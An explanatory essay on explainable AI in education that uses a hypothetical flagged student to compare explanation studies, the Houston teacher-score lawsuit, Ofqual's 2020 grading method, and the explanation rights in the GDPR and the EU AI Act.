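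Trainee teachers have less experience to draw on. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, built a tool that shows them how a neural network estimates a student's mastery of a topic. A trainee can change one of the student's answers and see how the estimate changes. In one example, a student who gets only the first of three questions right has an estimated mastery of 40%. With only the second right, the estimate would be 34%, so the first question counts more toward the estimate.

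A trainee who disagrees with an estimate can also enter a different one. In another example, the network estimates 52% but the trainee thinks 34% is closer. The tool then shows that a student at 34% would probably have got all three questions wrong. If the student got one right, the trainee has a reason to reconsider.

The researchers randomly divided 21 trainees into three groups of seven. All the trainees first judged some students' mastery without help and then tried the full tool. One group then judged new students with no tool, another with statistics such as question difficulty, and the third with both the statistics and the explanations.

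| Support for the second set of judgements | Fall in average error | Significant within the group? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 points | No (p = 0.55) |
| Statistics | 3.3 points | No (p = 0.45) |
| Statistics and explanations | 6.3 points | Yes (p = 0.009) |

The errors are in percentage points of mastery. The results in the table seem to favour explanations, but the improvements did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.46 for full support compared with none). With seven people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Wei and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

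The way the study measured error is also a problem. Nobody can observe a student's mastery, so the researchers estimated it with the same type of neural network, using about 25 questions per topic. These estimates broadly followed the students' actual results, but a trainee could still reduce the measured error by learning to agree with the network, even where it was wrong. The trainees also had their tools available during the second set of judgements, so the study did not test what they could do without help, as Michie's criterion requires.

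Questionnaires gave clearer results. Trainees with explanations became more aware of the purposes and limits of assessment, by an average of 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. This was significantly more than the rise of 0.34 points for trainees with statistics alone and 0.25 for those with no tool. But trainees with explanations reflected on their judgements no more than those with statistics alone. Seeing how difficult each question was may have been enough to make people think beyond the number of right answers.

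### Language models as guides to a dashboard

Many students need help to interpret a dashboard, and a language model can write that help cheaply. Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) tested such explanations in *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, using an open learner model based on performance factors analysis. Twelve people with university teaching experience saw dashboards for two simulated students. Each dashboard was shown with no explanation, with one written by human teachers, and with one written by a language model.

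The participants preferred the language model's text to the teachers'. They rated its explanations of the students' skills 1.34 standard deviations higher, and its advice on what to study next 0.95 higher. The differences are large, but the researchers acknowledge that the teachers' texts had flaws and that the group was small. Ratings of how well people understood what the system was supposed to do hardly changed.

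No students took part, so the study cannot show whether the text would help anyone learn. In the circuit-fault experiment, highly rated explanations did not measurably improve learning. Deriyeva and Paassen suggest that their participants may have valued the length and detail of the model's text, which could be a disadvantage for the weaker readers in Conati and colleagues' study.

A college could at least check such text for accuracy, because performance factors analysis is a readable formula. If the language model wrote that Ana's estimate was low because she worked too slowly, a teacher could see that the formula doesn't include speed.

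Feedback to teachers can also help their students. *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (McKenna, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) summarises trials presented by Gaowei Chen and colleagues, in which software analysed videos of lessons and charted who spoke and what kinds of question the teacher asked. Teachers who used the charts improved their classroom discussions more than teachers who reviewed videos without them, and their students learned more. The trials support showing teachers readable evidence about their own work, but they don't show that teachers need to know how the software classified each question, because the charts explained only the lesson.

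### What Ana, her teacher and the developer need

The developer of Ana's warning system needs it to be interpretable. Someone who can read the weights and the code can find faults that a friendly paragraph about Ana would not reveal, such as ungraded assignments counted as missed or five missed assignments treated as a sign of success.

Her teacher has to decide what to do about one student, often within a few minutes. A comprehensible system may be enough for this if its words refer to things the teacher can check. The teacher can check "Assignments 3 and 4 are missing" but not "low engagement". If the teacher suspects that the flag itself is wrong, they also need the formula and the records.

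Measured comprehensibility matters most for Ana, because she is supposed to improve. The test is whether she does better after reading the explanation, without looking at it again. She might learn that the missed assignments were practice for the next quiz, complete them and pass it. If she learns only that posting in the forum removes the flag, she will know no more about the subject than before.

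These needs can conflict within a single product. Conati and colleagues left out how their program had grouped earlier users because students might find it overwhelming, but a developer looking for a fault in the grouping would need that information. The simplest solution is to give students and developers different explanations of the same system, as long as the short one is consistent with the long one.

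### Guidance for schools

The European Digital Education Hub, an online community set up by the European Commission, reached a similar conclusion. In a report by its working group, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in education*, argue that one explanation cannot meet everyone's needs. They recommend that explanations have five features:

- **Clarity:** plain language, with more detail for those who want it.
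- **Relevance:** a connection to the course and a practical next step.
- **Specificity:** what data and what kind of model the system uses, and how uncertain the result is.
- **Traceability:** who is responsible for the system, and a record that an auditor can check.
- **Consistency:** similar explanations for similar students, and no contradictions between the short and detailed versions.

A message that followed this advice might tell Ana that she has missed three assignments and that completing the fourth would help her most with the next quiz. It might also tell her that the forum data may be incomplete and whom to contact about a mistake.

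Bellas and colleagues also want developers to design explanations with teachers, and schools to train staff to question what the systems produce. For automated marking, they recommend that teachers be able to see why a student received a particular mark, and that teachers tell students which criteria the system used and how much each one counted. They also recommend that teachers look for patterns the system may miss, such as different feedback for students from different backgrounds.

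This is sensible advice, but none of the five features requires anyone to check that an explanation is faithful to the model. The written account of Ana's forum posts and quiz results, from the earlier comparison of three products, could be clear, relevant and consistent while leaving out her missed assignments. Stated uncertainty also needs checking. The 86% confidence level in one of the report's examples is useful only if about 86 out of 100 such recommendations turn out to be right. A school should ask the supplier for evidence that the explanations are faithful and the confidence levels are accurate.

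### Should people learn more about AI instead?

Some researchers think people need both better explanations and enough background to use them. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that people can match their trust to a system's abilities only if they have a reasonably accurate idea of what it can do and where it fails. Forming that idea takes teaching, so they propose that schools make well-judged trust an explicit goal of lessons on machine learning.

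Their example is a unit on classifying animals. Students sort cards by hand, draw their rules as a decision tree, then write the rules as a program. At each stage they use an existing version, modify it and create their own. Ana's class could do the same with invented student records. Someone would probably notice that students with five missed assignments often pass, and the class could discuss why before anyone trusted the rule.

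Few school activities go this far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 machine-learning activities for schools. In almost 60% of its entries for supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, students only used a model without seeing it, pressed buttons or applied a finished model. Only two entries involved open-ended creation. In another review, of 133 activities, only about 3% covered both how an algorithm works and how it affects society.

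Issa and Romeike (2026) make a related argument about computing teachers, who already have experience making complicated processes teachable. They treat understandability as the result of explanations designed for teaching, not as a property of the model. This fits the evidence from tutors, where the same pages made hints clearer to some readers and more confusing to others.

Haritz and colleagues' proposal still needs testing. They cite research in which people who knew more about AI tended to trust black-box systems less, which would be an improvement only if they had trusted those systems too much before. A class that learned to distrust every flag would reject the system's good advice along with its mistakes. Researchers could test the lessons the same way they test explanations, by giving students right and wrong advice before and after the course.

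Teaching also takes time, and it could let suppliers shift the work of explaining onto schools. Knowing how decision trees work would help Ana understand a printed formula, but she could not learn from it that the formula gave a missed assignment 3 points or that three of her forum posts had failed to reach the system. Only the people who run the system can tell her this.

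## What explanation is owed for an automated decision in education?

Ana can't ignore a mark or a decision to remove her from a course, as she could a tutor's hint. If she thinks such a decision is wrong, she needs an explanation she can use to dispute it. Public disputes over teachers' jobs in Houston and exam grades in England show how much having such an explanation differs from knowing how a system works. Both systems used conventional statistics, so neither was too large for an expert to understand.

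### A secret score in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated these "value-added" scores with software it kept secret even from the district. Several teachers and their union sued the district. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas sets out the facts.

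Each teacher received one of five ratings, based on the teacher's score divided by its standard error (a measure of the score's uncertainty). If a teacher's students grew 2.9 points less than expected and the standard error was 1.5, the result was −1.93 and the rating was "below". With the same standard error, a shortfall of 3.1 points gave −2.07 and a rating of "well below". The difference could affect whether a teacher kept their job, because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

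The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. But teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them either. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. If the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

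The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The judge thought that a description of how the teachers' scores were produced was likewise no substitute for being able to check the calculation, and he allowed their claim to continue under the constitutional right to a fair process. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too flawed to be a rational way of judging teachers, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

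The case ended in a settlement. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them, according to a union announcement that Ravitch (2017) reposted in *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs, the teachers' union AFT reported.

Publishing the formula would have removed the secrecy that Burrell identifies as one cause of opacity, but to check a score, a teacher would also have needed the results of other teachers' students, because each score depended on them. Even a perfect check would have shown only that SAS had followed its own method. The judge noted that whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question.

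### A published method in England

In 2020, England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical method to stop grades from rising sharply. It described the method in more than 300 pages in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications in summer 2020*.

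For A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take, the method predicted what share of a school's students should get each grade in a subject:

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

The expected shares came from students' results in earlier exams, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students for whom Ofqual had those results. Suppose 20% of a school's previous history students got an A or better, but their expected share was 25%. The expected share for this year's students is 35%. If Ofqual has earlier results for all of this year's students, the prediction is 20 + (35 − 25) = 30%.

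In a class of 20, the six students at the top of the teachers' ranking would get at least an A. The seventh would get a B at best, whatever their work was like. (This leaves out some final national adjustments. Ofqual also gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, and used them alone in very small ones.)

About 39% of the A-level grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Four days later, after protests, Ofqual announced that students would get the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the method.

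The published method was interpretable to a statistician, and outsiders quickly identified its weaknesses. Publication did not help the student ranked seventh in the class, who could not improve the school's past results or challenge the teachers' ranking. Only schools could appeal, and only on limited grounds, such as that the data was incorrect or that past students were a poor guide to the current ones.

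Earlier disclosure might have made more difference, because with a few months' notice outsiders could have pointed out the problems before anyone lost a university place. Ofqual consulted on its general approach in the spring but published the full details on the day students got their results. The Royal Statistical Society had offered independent experts but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign.

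### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. People affected by such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In many cases, they can also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

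Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her only that it had given certain personal data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

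The court held that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the system did not excuse the company from this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

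The words "concise" and "intelligible" suggest a comprehensible system, while "actually applied" requires faithfulness, which Doran and colleagues left out of their definition. A language model's plausible guess about why the system flagged Ana would therefore not meet this standard. A long formula would not meet it either, even though it would make the system interpretable to an expert. The short formula in Ana's case probably would, if the college filled in her numbers.

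The Austrian court handling the case had worried that a company could send a false explanation without anyone knowing. Its expert wanted the woman to see other people's scores so that she could check her own. The Court of Justice did not give her that right. She can check her own data, but if the company claims that other information contains trade secrets or someone else's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. In Houston, by contrast, the teachers themselves had to be able to test their scores.

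Many educational decisions fall outside these rules because a person takes part in them. Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions, since teachers and exam board staff were involved. The college could say the same if Ana's teacher considers each flag carefully, but its case would be weaker if the teacher always followed the flags. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rules also apply only if the decision affects Ana significantly, and an email offering her a tutor probably doesn't.

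### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists these systems, includes four uses in education: deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

These duties apply only to the uses on the list, although Kieser and colleagues write that they apply to all AI in education. A program that only writes practice questions for teachers, for example, is not on the list. Kieser and colleagues also worry that the paperwork will discourage useful low-stakes tools, and they want finer categories. The worry is reasonable, since the second use covers evaluations that steer a student's learning, and many tutoring programs make such evaluations. Ana's warning system is harder to classify because it predicts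 a result instead of evaluating one. If the college used the system's flags to move students to a lower-level course, the third use would probably cover it.

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The college would have to assign trained people to oversee the system and give them the authority to overrule it. These people would need to understand the system's limits and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. The college would also have to tell students that it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

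Being able to "interpret the output" is a weaker requirement than interpretability in Doran and colleagues' sense. Ana's teacher has to know what a flag means and how often flags are wrong, but not how the model turns Ana's record into a score. The requirement is closer to NIST's use of "interpretability" for the meaning of an output.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The college would have to explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". For example, it might tell Ana that a committee moved her to another course because of the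 flag, her quiz results and her tutor's report. That would explain the committee's decision without revealing how the model works, so the article's wording fits a comprehensible system better than an interpretable one.

### Which duties apply now?

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission gives the same new date for systems listed in Annex III.

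| Rule | Applies from | Postponed? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR rights to information and to contest a decision | May 2018 | No |
| Ban on AI that infers students' emotions, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duty to support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025 | No, but the 2026 law weakened it |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 | No |
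| High-risk duties for the listed educational uses | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 took effect in August 2026 with most of the Act, because the 2026 law didn't change it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies educational systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A college could argue that students can't use the right before then.

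Some systems have even longer to comply. The duties generally apply to a system already in use by December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date. A state school could therefore buy a marking system in 2027 and not have to meet the high-risk requirements for almost three years.

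### How often is a flag wrong?

The hypothetical physics warning system described earlier shows why a student should ask what an accuracy figure means. These are its full results for 1,000 students:

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 50 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 900 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all students the system classified correctly: (30 + 900) / 1,000 = 93%. *Recall* is the share of failing students it flagged: 30 / 50 = 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged students who failed: 30 / 80 = 37.5%.

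A system that never flagged anyone would be useless, but its accuracy would be 95% because 950 students passed. Kieser and colleagues describe a recall of 60% as only slightly better than a coin toss. This understates the system's performance, because a coin would flag about half of the students who failed and also about 475 of those who passed, so its precision would be only 5%.

A flag is informative, since it raises the chance of failing from 5% to 37.5%, but a flagged student is still more likely to pass than fail. If the college offers tutoring to all 80 flagged students, the 50 mistaken flags waste some of the tutors' time, but if it removes all 80 from the course, it removes 50 people who would have passed.

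Precision is an average, and a system may be more certain about some students than others. Kieser and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty of each prediction, for example by running several models and comparing their results. They also think AI should generally not make high-impact decisions when uncertainty is high. An equally accurate formula with different weights might not have flagged Ana. If she knew this, she would have a good argument against being removed from the course.

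### What Ana needs to contest a flag

Ana can't prove that she will pass an exam she hasn't taken. She can still challenge the flag on other grounds, and each requires different information.

| Ground for the challenge | Example | What Ana needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | Three of her four forum posts never reached the system | The values the system used |
| The calculation is wrong | The code counts ungraded assignments as missed | The formula and the exact meaning of each input |
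| The prediction overlooks something | She was ill for two weeks and has since caught up | A person who will consider new facts |
| The consequence is too severe | The college removes everyone with a flag | The system's precision and the college's policy |

A counterfactual explanation can help with the first of these if the college chooses the right one. The original formula gave Ana 12 points, and it is true that "one fewer missed assignment would have removed the flag", but this gives her no reason to think about her forum posts. "Three more forum posts would have removed the flag" is just as true, and since Ana had written those posts, she would know at once that something was wrong. It is safer to send her all the values, which in her case are only three numbers.

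She also needs to know what will happen because of the flag, who can change the decision, and how long she has to object. Explanation methods don't provide this information. An explanation that arrives after the college has given her place to someone else is of little use, even if it is completely faithful.

### Automated marking

A mark is easier to contest than a prediction because the work being judged already exists. If software gives Ana's essay 11 out of 20 and the pass mark is 12, another person can read the essay and mark it again. The second marker doesn't need to know how the software works, but should not see the software's mark first, since it could influence their own.

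Ana still needs to see her answers, the criteria, the marks for each criterion and the passages that gained or lost marks, so that she can decide whether to ask for a second mark. If the software reports that she gave no evidence for her second point, she can check her second paragraph. Such comments are useful even if they don't describe the software's internal calculation. But to show that the software treats a whole group of students unfairly, someone will have to test it on many scripts.

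Students in the EU may already have a right to see their written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them. In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled that both are personal data, which people can generally ask to see.

The errors to look for depend on how developers built the software. Kieser and colleagues point out that final answers alone are a poor measure of problem-solving in physics, because much of the skill is in the working. Software trained only on final answers might give no credit to a student who used the right method but made one slip in arithmetic. They also found that an older language tool associated the word "field" more with mechanics than with electricity, although physicists use it in both. A marking program built on that tool might undervalue a good answer about electric fields.

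Human markers also make mistakes and can be inconsistent when tired, so a fair test would compare how much the software disagrees with human markers to how much they disagree with one another. It would also check unusual answers separately, because software could come within one mark of a human on 95% of scripts and still fail every student who used a valid method that was not in its training data.

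### Explanations, or accuracy and appeals?

Some critics think a right to an explanation is the wrong remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that people harmed by an algorithm often want someone to put things right more than they want to know how it happened. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. A college could instead spend its money on testing the system, hearing appeals and having staff review decisions.

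Testing is essential because explanations and appeals don't help students whom the system should have flagged but didn't. In the physics example, 20 students failed without a warning. They had no flag to question and probably didn't know that the system had assessed them. The college can count these students only by comparing predictions with results. It could then lower the threshold for a flag, which would catch more of them but also produce more mistaken flags.

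But a good test result doesn't protect a student whose record is wrong. The system could be right about 93% of students and still flag Ana because of a failed data transfer. A system can also do better in tests than in real use. Ofqual tried its method on results from 2019, but teachers had not ranked students that year, so it ranked them by their actual exam marks. The test could not show how well the method would work when teachers ranked students imperfectly.

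Human review works only if the reviewer has the information and the freedom to disagree. Houston's school district argued that an official hearing a teacher's case could disregard the score. The judge did not believe this, because the district used the same score to decide which teachers it wanted to leave. Review also takes time. At 20 minutes each, the 80 flags would take about 27 hours to review, and all 1,000 students would take more than 330.

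The case for explanations is strongest here, because they make appeals and reviews possible. The Court of Justice gave this as the main purpose of the right to an explanation, because people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. But an explanation is worth little without an effective appeal. In 2020, a student in England could have received a concise and faithful explanation: "You would have got an A if your teachers had ranked you sixth instead of seventh." This would have met much of the standard that the court later set, but it would not have changed the student's B.

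What a college should provide depends on how it uses the output. If a flag leads only to an offer of tutoring, a short explanation with Ana's three numbers is enough, though the college should also test how many struggling students the flag misses. If Ana could lose a qualification or her place on the course because of the output, she should also get the rule, the error rates and a new decision from someone who is free to reach a different one. A college that can't provide these can follow the Houston settlement and stop using the score for that purpose.
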